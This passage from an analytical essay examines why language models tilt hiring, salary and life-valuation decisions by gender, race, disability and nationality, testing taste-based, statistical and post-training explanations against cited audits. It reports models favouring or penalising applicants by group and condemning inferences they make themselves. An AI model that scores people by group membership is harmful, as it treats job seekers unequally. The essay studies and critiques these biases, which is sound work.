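where a positive gap favours women. They reasoned that a model which uses gender to guess at missing facts should rely on it less as the résumé supplies more of them. They therefore called β statistical bias and α taste-based bias. Only Llama3-8b and Claude 3 Sonnet had a significant β, so they classified the tilts of the other eight models as taste-based.

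The estimates don't support that conclusion. For four of the models, the table shows the gap that the equation implies for a 600-word résumé (the natural logarithm of 600 is about 6.4) and the actual gap on full résumés, averaged over the three industries.

| Model | α ("taste") | β ("statistical") | Implied gap at 600 words | Actual gap, full résumés |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.245 | 0.0145 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
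| GPT-4o | 0.064 | 0.0655 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.538 | −0.0628 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.553 | −0.0660 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, α is the predicted gap for a one-word résumé. A model has the least information at that length, so guessing from gender should matter most there. A taste in Becker's sense is what remains when information is complete, so the gap on long résumés is a better measure of it. The two measures rank the models in nearly opposite orders. For example, GPT-4o has the smallest α of the four models but the largest gap on full résumés.

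GPT-4o's gap in favour of women also grows as the résumé gets longer, although a gap caused by statistical inference should shrink with more information. Perhaps the model had a taste-based preference for women that an inference favouring men partly offset on short résumés. Or perhaps it gave very short résumés the same score regardless of gender, and these ties hid the preference.

The classification also depended on a strict threshold. To correct for running 100 tests, the researchers required a p-value below 0.0005 for each. But they counted a failure to detect β as evidence of taste, so the strict threshold made a finding of taste more likely. GPT-4o missed the threshold with a p-value of 0.0012. At a threshold of 0.01, five of the ten models would have had a significant β.

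A gap that stayed the same at every résumé length would not prove a taste. A longer résumé still doesn't show whether someone will arrive on time or leave within a year, so a constant gap could come from a belief that women are more reliable, or from a fixed response to the words "Gender: Female". *JobFair* raises the possibility that the models were reacting to the political views they associate with men.

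The résumé version with no gender line is more informative than the regression. GPT-3.5 gave it an average rank of 1.87, close to 1.90 for the female version and well ahead of 2.24 for the male one, which looks like a penalty for men. GPT-4o gave the female version 1.64, the male version 2.09 and the unlabelled version 2.27. It seems to have rewarded women, but it also ranked the male version above the unlabelled one, which a taste for women cannot explain.

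### Exchange rates between lives

The strongest claim that models have preferences over groups comes from research outside hiring. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that large models have coherent value systems, some of which rank human lives by nationality. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Their method starts with forced choices. The prompt describes two outcomes, asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers repeated each comparison in both orders and used the frequencies to give every outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

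P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability using the normal distribution. They then varied the number of lives, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

utility = a × ln(N) + b

An exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which two countries' curves give equal utility. If both curves have the same slope *a*, the rate is e raised to the power (difference in *b*) ÷ *a*, so it is very sensitive to the slope. With a difference in *b* of 0.5, a slope of 1 gives a rate of about 1.6, while a slope of 0.2 gives about 12. A rate of ten to one can come from a mild preference between countries in a model that responds only weakly to the number of lives.

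The choices were not random. If a model picked by coin toss, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the internal activity of larger models. This shows that the models carry information about the ranking, but not that the ranking would affect decisions in another setting, such as hiring.

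*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested what happens when a model may decline to choose, by asking GPT-4o to compare 11 countries in every possible pair. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it answered "No preference" for every pair. Neutral options also drew many answers in *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covered other models and topics. It asked 24 models about their preferences and offered the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends", and the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%.

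Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking is largely a product of the forced choice, but that may go too far. A neutral answer could itself be a habit from post-training, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny any preference between countries when asked outright. The forced choices do reveal some consistent lean, since an indifferent model would have no reason to favour the same countries repeatedly. But a lean that appears only when the model has no other option is much weaker than a willingness to sacrifice nine extra lives. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates, so they did not test the ten-to-one figure directly.

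A more basic problem with reading these rates as tastes is that the experiment does not account for the model's beliefs about the people saved. The model could make assumptions about their age, for example, or how likely they were to get help elsewhere. A taste in Becker's sense is what remains after accounting for such beliefs. The prompt also does not say that the people in the other option die, so a model could treat the question as a comparison of two pieces of news. The experiment is decent evidence that GPT-4o leans towards some nationalities in forced choices, but poor evidence that it values lives differently by nationality. It also does not explain why models favour women or Black applicants for jobs.

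### Borrowed tastes

A model that has no preference about a group may still act on other people's preferences. Bunel and Tovar surveyed 1,110 students at three French universities on how they judge this kind of discrimination. They read about a restaurant owner on a distant planet who had to hire ten waiters from 20 applicants, half of them from a group that it would be costly to hire from. The story said the owner had no prejudice. In one version the customers disliked the group, in another the owner could not tell its good workers from its bad ones, and in a third the owner had heard that its members were less competent on average. The students said how many of the group it would be fair to hire, and the researchers counted an answer of three or fewer as accepting discrimination.

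When no leader in the story called for fair treatment, 47% of the students accepted discrimination to please customers, 43% accepted it when the owner could not judge the applicants, and 29% accepted it when it was based on the group's reputation. Acceptance rose from 33% when treating everyone equally would lose the owner a quarter of the profit to 46% when it would lose three quarters. Yet when asked directly, 78% of the same students said that unequal treatment is unfair.

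In *The Customer Is Always Right*, Bunel, Tovar and Lefebvre (2026) ran a published survey experiment that varied the same factors on 18 language models. The models responded in the same direction as people, but customers' taste increased their acceptance of discrimination far more than it did that of the human respondents. The models also reacted more strongly to moral instructions. Telling a model to adopt a persona had little effect, and differences between models came more from post-training than from size.

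This evidence concerns what models treat as acceptable, which is different from what they choose when nobody mentions customers. But it makes borrowed taste a serious candidate, because a model that gives so much weight to customers' wishes might also act on wishes it only infers. The direction of the tilts limits this explanation. Human employers have mostly discriminated against Black applicants, so a model that copied them would too. To favour Black applicants, it would have to infer that the employer, or whoever reads its answer, wants more of them. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps when the prompt described a company's culture, which fits this account but could have other causes. A direct test would be to tell the model that the employer and its customers have no preference between groups, then check whether the tilt disappears.

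Models sometimes infer preferences from very thin evidence. In an experiment with two invented currencies, *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told models that people had chosen, for instance, 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. The larger number is enough to explain that choice, but the models still favoured options paid in Tenits. The effect was nearly as strong as when people actually preferred one currency (0.72 against 0.82 standard deviations), and GPT-4o's explanations attributed a preference to people every time. If most of an employer's recent hires were women for unrelated reasons, a model shown the list might similarly infer that the employer prefers women, although the experiment involved only money.

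## Statistical discrimination: using the group to infer the individual

An employer can discriminate statistically without preferring one group to another or having prejudiced customers to please. When a résumé gives too little information about how someone will work, the employer may use the applicant's group to guess. Unlike indulging a taste, guessing from correct group averages raises output, so competition does not discourage it. The practice still breaks the equal-treatment standard.

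### The signal-extraction model

Edmund Phelps set out the idea in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). An employer wants to know an applicant's quality, *q*, but sees only a signal of it, *s*, such as a test score. The signal is quality plus a random error. Within the applicant's group, quality has an average *m* and a variance σ_q², while the error has an average of zero and a variance σ_e². If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate is

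expected quality = (1 − γ) × m + γ × s, where γ = σ_q² ÷ (σ_q² + σ_e²)

The number γ is the signal's *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. When γ is 1, the score measures quality perfectly and the group is irrelevant; when γ is 0, the score is pure noise and the employer can use only the group average. For values in between, the estimate falls between the score and the group average. This is sound statistics, because a very high score on a noisy test is probably partly due to luck.

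Suppose two groups have averages of 50 and 46, the test is equally reliable for both, and an applicant from each group scores 60. With γ at 0.5, the employer expects 55 from the first applicant and 53 from the second, a gap of 2 points. With γ at 0.8, the estimates are 58 and 57.2, a gap of 0.8. When both applicants have the same score, the gap is always (1 − γ) × 4, so it shrinks as the test becomes more reliable. In *JobFair*, Wang and colleagues relied on this property when they cut résumés to different lengths.

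The model also implies a trade-off rate. An applicant from the group with the lower average needs a score that is higher by (1 − γ) × 4 ÷ γ to make up for it, which is 4 points when γ is 0.5 and 1 point when it is 0.8. An employer with a taste worth 4 points on the test would make the same choices as an employer who relies on the group average when γ is 0.5. An observer could tell the two apart only if the quality of the information changed.

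### When the signal is noisier for one group

Groups with the same average can still fare differently. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain, in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977), examined what happens when a signal is less reliable for one group, perhaps because employers know little about its schools. Let both averages be 50, with a reliability of 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B:

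| Score | Expected quality, group A | Expected quality, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70 = 66 | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 34 | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 40 |

Strong applicants from group B lose 6 points and weak ones gain 6. A correspondence experiment could therefore find a penalty, an advantage or no difference, depending on how strong the researcher made the résumés.

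The employer's standards matter for the same reason. If quality has a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, the employer's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 × √γ, or 8.9 for group A and 7.1 for group B. An employer who accepts only applicants with estimates above 60 takes 13% of group A and 8% of group B. If the employer instead rejects only those below 40, it takes 87% of group A and 92% of group B.

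Aigner and Cain pointed out that this version does not explain why a group would be paid less on average, because the gains of its weak members offset the losses of its strong ones. They therefore added an employer who dislikes risk. The employer's uncertainty about quality after seeing the score has a variance of σ_q² × (1 − γ), which is 20 for group A and 50 for group B. If the employer subtracts a tenth of that variance from each estimate, each estimate falls by 2 points in group A and 5 in group B.

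Something similar could happen in a language model whose training text contains less about some groups' careers than others'. If a model treated men's résumés as less reliable than women's, it would favour women among strong candidates and men among weak ones. An audit that reported only the average over all candidates would miss this reversal.

### False beliefs and self-fulfilling ones

The formula uses the employer's beliefs about *m* and γ, which may be wrong. Suppose that both groups average 50, but the employer thinks that one averages 46. Members of that group then lose 2 points when γ is 0.5. This is called inaccurate statistical discrimination. The employer's choices look just like those of someone with correct beliefs, but they lead to worse hires, and learning the group's true average would remove the reason for making them.

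Language models reproduce false generalisations about groups that could matter in hiring. Stanford University (2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT wrote résumés for hypothetical people. From the same starting information, it made the women younger and less experienced than the men, and gave older men higher ratings. The research also covered 1.4 million images and videos and nine language models. According to Walsh, women appeared younger than men across 3,495 occupational and social categories, with the largest gap in high-status, well-paid occupations. If a screening model inferred age and experience in the same way from résumés with few dates, it would mark women down for lacking experience they had.

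A belief can also be correct only because employers act on it. Kenneth Arrow described this in *The Theory of Discrimination* (1973). Suppose that a worker can prepare for a skilled job at a cost of $5,000, and that the job pays $8,000 more than the alternative. If employers give the job to 80% of the prepared workers in one group, preparation is worth $6,400 on average, which is more than it costs. If they doubt another group and give the job to only half of its prepared workers, preparation is worth $4,000, which is less than it costs, so few in that group will prepare. The employers then find fewer qualified people there, just as they expected. Text about the labour market records the results of such cycles, so a model that learned the averages faithfully would also learn the effects of discrimination, with nothing to mark them as effects.

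### Knowing that employers discriminate

A model can also predict that a group will do badly without predicting that its members work less well. Its training text includes a great deal about pay gaps and callback experiments, which describe how employers behave. The right salary to request depends partly on what an employer will agree to pay, so a model that predicts equal productivity for men and women could still give a woman a lower figure.

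*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested four models on 80,000 requests for salary advice in which only the name indicated gender. The salary targets they recommended were on average $5,820 higher for men than for women, with gaps from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for a Claude model. The models also suggested a negotiating range that was $2,961 wider for men. These results show that the models associate men with higher pay, but not whether the models rate men's work more highly or predict that employers will.

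A language model may reflect real differences between men's and women's jobs but not the differences in their pay. *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023) compared an early ChatGPT's job suggestions for men and women with American labour statistics. The suggestions often followed the real proportions of men and women in each job, but ChatGPT's salary estimates for the two were almost equal. LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, estimated unequal salaries, although the differences were smaller than the real ones.

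The wording of a hiring prompt can therefore change the answer. "Which candidate is more likely to get the job?" asks for a prediction of the employer's behaviour, including any prejudice, whereas "Which candidate would do the job better?" does not. In an audit that uses the first question, the model may favour one group because it predicts that employers will discriminate.

### Scores that follow the make-up of the occupation

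The best evidence of inference from gender in hiring comes from *Automating inequality?*, which a team at Bocconi University published in *PNAS* in November 2026. Under the plan the team registered in advance, language models would write application documents and then screen them, with the job seeker's gender given as female, given as male or left out (Elass, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, 2024). The main experiment used 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, written by six models (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026).

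*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press account, describes how six models from different developers, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, scored men and women. The scores were almost equal when averaged over all occupations, but the average hid gaps in opposite directions. In occupations where women hold less than a tenth of the jobs, they scored about 2.7% lower than men and were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass a simulated first screening. In occupations where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, they scored higher than men by about the same margin.

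In Phelps's terms, the models acted as if women had a lower *m* than men in male-dominated occupations and a higher one in female-dominated occupations. If they got those averages from the share of women in each job, the inference is bad. The small share of women among firefighters is weak evidence of how well the women who apply would fight fires. If women face extra obstacles entering an occupation, those with relevant experience might even be better than the average man in it.

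Part of the gap arose before the models scored any résumés. When they wrote résumés for women, they more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties that seldom lead to promotion. A program trained to guess the intended gender was right 81% of the time, even after the researchers had removed names, pronouns and other direct signs. The models also scored the same document differently when the researchers switched the gender label, so wording was not the only cause.

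The team then gave the models fuller details of each candidate's education and experience. The résumés written for men and women became more alike, which fits the theory, since the models had fewer details to guess. The bias in scoring remained, which is harder to explain as inference because better information should have raised γ and narrowed the gap. The models could still have been inferring something that education and experience do not reveal, such as whether a woman would stay long in a mostly male trade.

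Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). The scores rose regardless of occupation, so the instruction did more than cancel the penalty in male-dominated jobs.

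The salary recommendations are the easiest part to explain by knowledge of what employers pay. When the gender was stated, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where the real pay gap is especially large, the difference could reach about $186. When only a name indicated gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 recommended more.

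Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found the same dependence on occupation in a different labour market. They made more than 14,000 synthetic CVs representative of Mexico, in six occupational categories, and had one model score them, changing only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs for traditionally masculine jobs such as truck driver scored higher when presented as men's, as did men's CVs for nursing and primary school teaching when presented as women's.

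Carrasco Farré suggests that such opposing gaps explain why earlier audits contradicted one another. They probably explain some of the contradictions, since two audits with different mixes of jobs could report opposite averages. But they cannot explain all of them, because the models that An, Huang and colleagues tested favoured women in both kinds of occupation.

### Looking for the estimate inside the model

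A tilt is statistical discrimination only if the applicant's group changes the model's estimate of their ability and that estimate changes the decision. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such an estimate inside three small open models. They recorded each model's internal activity on sentences that suggest an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and on sentences that suggest a novice. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and how far the model's activity lies along it serves as an expertise score.

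The score does affect hiring. Fuentes and Mueller gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job and pushed the models' activity along the expertise direction. Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate rose from 49.6% to 74.6%, and it fell to 24.8% when they pushed the other way. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.3% of the applicants without any push and 41.2% with the negative push.

The evidence that race or gender affects the score is much weaker. In a separate task, users asked professional questions and mentioned their demographic group. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. When users also stated a relevant occupation, the differences usually narrowed in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, as the signal-extraction model predicts, but often widened in Gemma-2-9B. The paper's text describes these racial differences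 as biases, but the caption to the same results reports no significant differences by gender or race. The experiment shows that an estimate of ability can control a hiring decision, but not that it causes the models to favour some demographic groups.

### Using base rates and condemning their use

Models can draw conclusions about a person from gender. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a puzzle that psychologists had earlier given to people. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor, then makes a new estimate after being told that one of the two, say the woman, recently performed surgery. The median first estimate was 73% for GPT-4o and about 67% for Claude, so both models used the *base rate*, the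 fact that men are more common among doctors than among nurses.

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update such an estimate:

odds after = odds before × (share of doctors who perform surgery ÷ share of nurses who do)

Suppose that 30% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery, so that doctors are 30 times as likely to operate. If we start from GPT-4o's estimate of 73% that the man is the doctor, the odds that a man who has operated is the doctor are 2.7 × 30 = 81 to 1, or 98.8%. For a woman, the odds are 0.37 × 30 = 11 to 1, or 91.7%. Gender still makes some difference, but it would make none if nurses never performed surgery, because whoever operated would have to be the doctor. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who operate at exactly 0%, whereas people had allowed for a few. The models' final estimates were close to the Bayesian answer.

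In another experiment, the models first solved a similar puzzle about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man more likely to be a doctor. They rated this opinion from 1 to 7 on fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on every item and Claude's was 1, while people's medians were 3 to 4. In a related test with imaginary money, Claude gave Person X nothing for this view, but 15 cents for saying that both were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave almost the same amount either way.

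Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models condemn someone for an inference they had just made themselves. The charge is fair for the human participants but doubtful for the models. By the models' own figures, only doctors perform surgery, so the man and the woman are both certain to be doctors and Person X is wrong.

A pilot study gives better support. In it, Person X judged that a man who had poured concrete was more likely to be a construction worker than a woman who had done the same, and made similar judgments about butchers and firefighters. Plenty of people pour concrete without doing it for a living, so gender is informative in that case. Both models still rated Person X harshly for all three occupations, while people were milder and did not significantly condemn the judgment about construction workers. But Vitali and Banaji did not collect the models' own estimates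 in these cases, so the inconsistency is likely but not demonstrated.

Given a hiring prompt, a model might use gender as it does in a probability puzzle, or it might avoid any conclusion that resembles Person X's. Avoiding such conclusions would suppress statistical discrimination without removing the beliefs behind it.

### Stereotypes from chance

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models form beliefs about groups from their own experience as well as from training text. The model acts as a consultant who fills jobs in a fictional city, with the goal of making as many successful hires as possible. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model picks an applicant and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded.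 Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model is not told this.

The jobs belong to four classes, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both, and janitors rank low on both. Wu and colleagues measured how unevenly the groups ended up across the classes:

stratification index = 2 − average entropy of the groups' job distributions

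Entropy, measured in bits, is 2 if a group's jobs are spread evenly over the four classes, 1 if they are split equally between two classes, and 0 if they are all in one. The index runs in the opposite direction, from 0 for an even spread to 2 for complete segregation.

| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, reasoning in writing first | 0.89 |
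| Average of the newest models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Even random assignment produces some segregation, because 40 hires never split perfectly evenly. In most models, the jobs a group received varied from run to run about as much as they did with people, so associations with the invented names cannot explain much of the segregation. Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception, because its assignments varied much less when it answered directly. This suggests that the names or the order of the applicants had some influence.

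A short calculation shows how chance can produce a stereotype. If the decision-maker starts with no idea of a group's success rate and treats every rate as equally likely, then after *k* successes in *n* attempts the expected rate is

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

One successful Tufa doctor raises the estimated chance of success for Tufa doctors from 1/2 to 2/3, while the estimate for the other groups stays at 1/2. A model that always picks from the group with the highest estimate will hire another Tufa doctor, who will probably succeed too. Each choice is reasonable given the estimates, but the model never hires from the other groups, so its estimates continue to favour Tufa doctors even though the others are just as good.

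The game does not quite establish that the models had such a belief. Everyone succeeds 90% of the time, so any way of hiring produces 36 successes on average, and a model that repeats whatever worked last time does as well on average as one that hires any other way. Its choices would be just as segregated if it had no opinion about the groups it passed over. The human participants in the original experiment did form opinions, and afterwards described some groups as more competent or caring than others.

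Newer and larger models segregated the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4's segregation index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that scored better on BBQ, a standard test of social bias based on single questions, tended to do worse in the hiring game, so a good score on such a test doesn't mean a model will avoid segregating groups.

Wu and colleagues tried several remedies. Having the model reason in writing before each choice helped slightly, but the effect was often not significant. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random, had no significant effect on three of the four models tested and lowered the index for the fourth, Qwen 2.5-72B, only to 0.91. When the team replaced the jobs with refugee resettlement or the assignment of military conscripts and removed the points for success, the average index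 was still 1.13 and 1.26, respectively. Changing the success rates or adding more features to the task reduced segregation, though not reliably. Making diversity part of the stated goal was the most dependable remedy. It gave the model a reason to try groups it had neglected, and trying them supplies the evidence needed to correct a false belief.

This mechanism cannot have produced the tilts in ordinary audits, because each request is separate and the model gets no data on how a hire turned out. It could matter when an employer uses a model as a long-running agent with a record of earlier hires.

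### The direction of the tilts

The simplest version of statistical discrimination predicts the wrong direction for most of the biases in tuned models. Decades of text describe men holding most of the senior and best-paid jobs and employers passing over Black applicants. A model that learned group averages from such text should expect less from women and Black applicants and rate them lower. Instead, most tuned models favour women, and many favour Black applicants. The penalties for disabled candidates and Black men do run in the direction the theory predicts. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports the penalty for Black men in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

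A defender of the theory can reply that the beliefs may be favourable. The same text reports that girls get better school grades than boys and that women earn more university degrees than men in many countries. A model might also allow for discrimination itself. If women have to overcome obstacles to build a given record, that record understates their quality. Let *h* be the size of the understatement in points. The employer should add *h* to the score before using the formula, so the gap in the group's favour becomes

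gap = γ × h − (1 − γ) × (shortfall in the group average)

With a shortfall of 4 points and an *h* of 3, the gap is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 when γ is 0.5, which is a small penalty. When γ is 0.8, the gap is 2.4 − 0.8 = +1.6, which is an advantage. The same beliefs can therefore count against a woman with a short résumé and in favour of one with a long résumé. GPT-4o's results in *JobFair* fit this pattern, since the advantage for women grew as the résumé got longer.

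This version also predicts that the allowance will be largest where the obstacles are largest, but the evidence is against it. Women should gain most in male-dominated occupations, yet the Bocconi team and Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa found that they did worst there. Disabled applicants should gain more than women, since human employers penalise them heavily and women hardly at all, but models whose ratings change with disability tend to rate disabled applicants lower. The theory can explain these results only by assuming a different belief for each group and occupation, and nobody has shown that the models have those beliefs.

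More plausibly, inference from text explains only part of the pattern. It may account for why women do better in some occupations than in others, while a separate influence raises their scores in all of them. If that general influence were strong, women would be ahead nearly everywhere, as An, Huang and colleagues found, and if it were weak, the gaps would nearly cancel out, as they did in the Bocconi study. The general influence is unlikely to come from the text alone. Models learn most of their information about groups before post-training, so a tilt inferred from it should already be visible in base models, but Wang, Shen and Thaler found much larger tilts in the tuned versions. Post-training might merely teach a model to apply associations it had already learned, but then the tilts should mostly run in the same direction as those associations, and for women and Black applicants they do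 not.

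## Overcorrection: tilts produced by post-training

Tuned models have larger tilts than the base models behind them, so post-training is the obvious place to look for a source. One popular explanation is that developers overcorrected when they tried to stop their models from discriminating against women and minorities. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, suggests that the higher ratings for women and people of colour in the audit by Gaebler and colleagues "may signal overcorrection in post-training". The explanation also fits the contrast between GPT-3.5-turbo, which favoured White and male applicants in one audit, and most later models. Neither observation tests the explanation, because neither comes from comparing a model before and after post-training.

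### A claim about origin

Overcorrection explains where a tilt came from, while taste and statistical discrimination explain how the model chooses, so a tilt can be an overcorrection and also reflect taste or statistical discrimination. Post-training might give a model a taste for hiring women, a belief that women are more able than men with the same record, or a habit of reacting to the word "female".

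Strictly, overcorrection means that the model was biased against a group, developers trained it to remove the bias, and this training made it favour the group. If the base model already favoured the group, post-training has amplified an existing tilt. If the training had nothing to do with bias, the tilt is a side effect. There is some evidence for each.

### How anti-bias training could overshoot

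Suppose a developer collects thousands of requests that contain insults or stereotypes and pairs them with answers that object. Most of the requests target groups that often face prejudice, so many answers defend women and few defend men. Training then strengthens whatever makes those answers more probable. That could be a rule like "do not judge people by their sex" or one like "speak well of women", because both produce the same reply to an insult against women. The two rules give different results only when a man and a woman compete for something, and the collection may contain no such case. If the model has partly learned the second rule, it will rate a résumé slightly higher when it states "Gender: Female".

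In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) asked the company's model Claude 2 to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, and varied the person's age, race and gender. The model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and disfavoured people over 60. The researchers similarly suggested that the model might have over-generalised from training prompts meant to counter racism and sexism, but they did not test this.

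Preference tuning has a further reason to overshoot. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers by minimising

loss = −ln σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). When the preferred answer leads by 2 points the loss is 0.127, and when it leads by 4 the loss is 0.018. A bigger lead always lowers the loss, so nothing in the formula marks the point where prejudice ends and favouritism begins.

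*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports an example of this in a small Llama model trained to stop preferring stereotyped sentences. The paper measures the preference with a score on which 50 means no preference. Supervised training on equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences rarely took the score below 50. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning that applies a loss like the one above directly to the language model, kept pushing the score down, and the bias reversed unless the training was carefully controlled.

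Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) report the clearest recorded case of a model's bias reversing, in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They asked models whether to admit a student to a law school course and changed only the student's race. With no special instruction, their largest model was 3 points less likely to admit a Black student than a White one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback narrowed that gap but did not close it. When the prompt also told the model not to rely on race, the gap closed after about 600 training steps and then reversed. When the model reasoned in writing about how to avoid bias, the gap closed after about 200 steps, and the fully trained model favoured Black students by 7 points.

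This meets the strict definition, but the model overshot only when the prompt included the instruction. Training alone left the bias in its original direction. The tilts in current models appear without such an instruction, so either stronger training or something else must cause them.

### Ten matched pairs of models

Wang, Shen and Thaler made the largest comparison of models before and after post-training. They used US labour statistics to create job candidates for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. Each candidate had a set number of years of education and work experience, a grade average, levels in five general skills and, in some occupations, technology skills. GPT-4o turned these details into neutrally worded résumés without names or pronouns. The researchers then added a block of text to each résumé stating the candidate's gender, race and disability status.

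For each of 177 occupations, the researchers created 100 candidates and eight versions of each, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. They drew 400 pairs from these 800 résumés, never pairing two versions of the same candidate. Each model therefore made 177 × 400 = 70,800 choices.

The study covered 29 models, 20 tuned and nine base. The nine base models form ten matched pairs with their tuned versions, because two tuned versions of one Qwen model share a base. All ten pairs come from the open families Llama, Qwen and Olmo, since the OpenAI and Google models in the study have no public base version.

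The 20 tuned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. All 20 favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but some favoured disabled candidates while others favoured non-disabled ones. The researchers found no significant extra effect of belonging to two of the groups at once, so the effects roughly add up.

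The study's main result comes from the matched pairs. The table shows the log ratios for the three groups and the corresponding coefficients for qualifications. Each tuned value is the sum of the published base coefficient and the published change after post-training.

| Characteristic | Base models | Tuned models | Tuned ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.0255 | +0.1263 | 5.0 |
| Black | +0.0187 | +0.0960 | 5.1 |
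| Disabled | −0.0345 | −0.0871 | 2.5 |
| One year of education | +0.0214 | +0.0967 | 4.5 |
| One year of work experience | +0.0938 | +0.3994 | 4.3 |
| Grade average, one standard deviation | +0.1422 | +0.4964 | 3.5 |
| Technology skills | +0.0881 | +0.2953 | 3.4 |
| General skills, one standard deviation | +0.0741 | +0.3041 | 4.1 |

Wang and colleagues express the changes as increases of 396% for women, 413% for Black candidates and 152% for the disability penalty. The effect for women thus became about five times as large. The percentages are imprecise because the starting values are so small. If the tuned coefficient for women is held fixed, the increase ranges from about 270% to 650% across the 95% interval of the base coefficient.

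The base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates before post-training, so their hiring decisions showed no bias against either group to correct. Developers may have been responding to prejudice in other output, such as stories or jokes, but "amplification" describes these hiring figures better than "overcorrection". The disability penalty was also present in the base models and grew, so it is not overcorrection.

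### How much of the change concerns the groups

The weights on qualifications also rose, by 235% to 352%. This matters because the coefficients in such a regression depend on how noisy the choices are. Suppose a model values a candidate at

value = b₁ × group + b₂ × education + … + noise

The regression can only estimate b₁ ÷ s, where s is the spread of the noise. If post-training halves s, every estimated coefficient doubles, even though the model gives group the same weight relative to education.

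The base models' choices were extremely noisy. The table implies that when two candidates differ only by four years of education, a base model picks the better educated one 52% of the time and a tuned model 60% of the time. The regression explains almost none of the variation in the base models' choices. Its pseudo-R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) is about zero for base models and 0.29 for tuned models.

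Post-training also makes answers less random in other tasks. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked Olmo-3-7B to make thousands of arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, 30 times each. The base model gave the same answer in more than 65% of samples on 17.8% of the prompts. That share rose to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

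Dividing a group's coefficient by that of a qualification cancels the noise. Wang and colleagues do not publish these trade-off rates for the matched pairs, but they follow from the coefficients above:

| Group | Years of education: base | Years of education: tuned | Years of work experience: base | Years of work experience: tuned |
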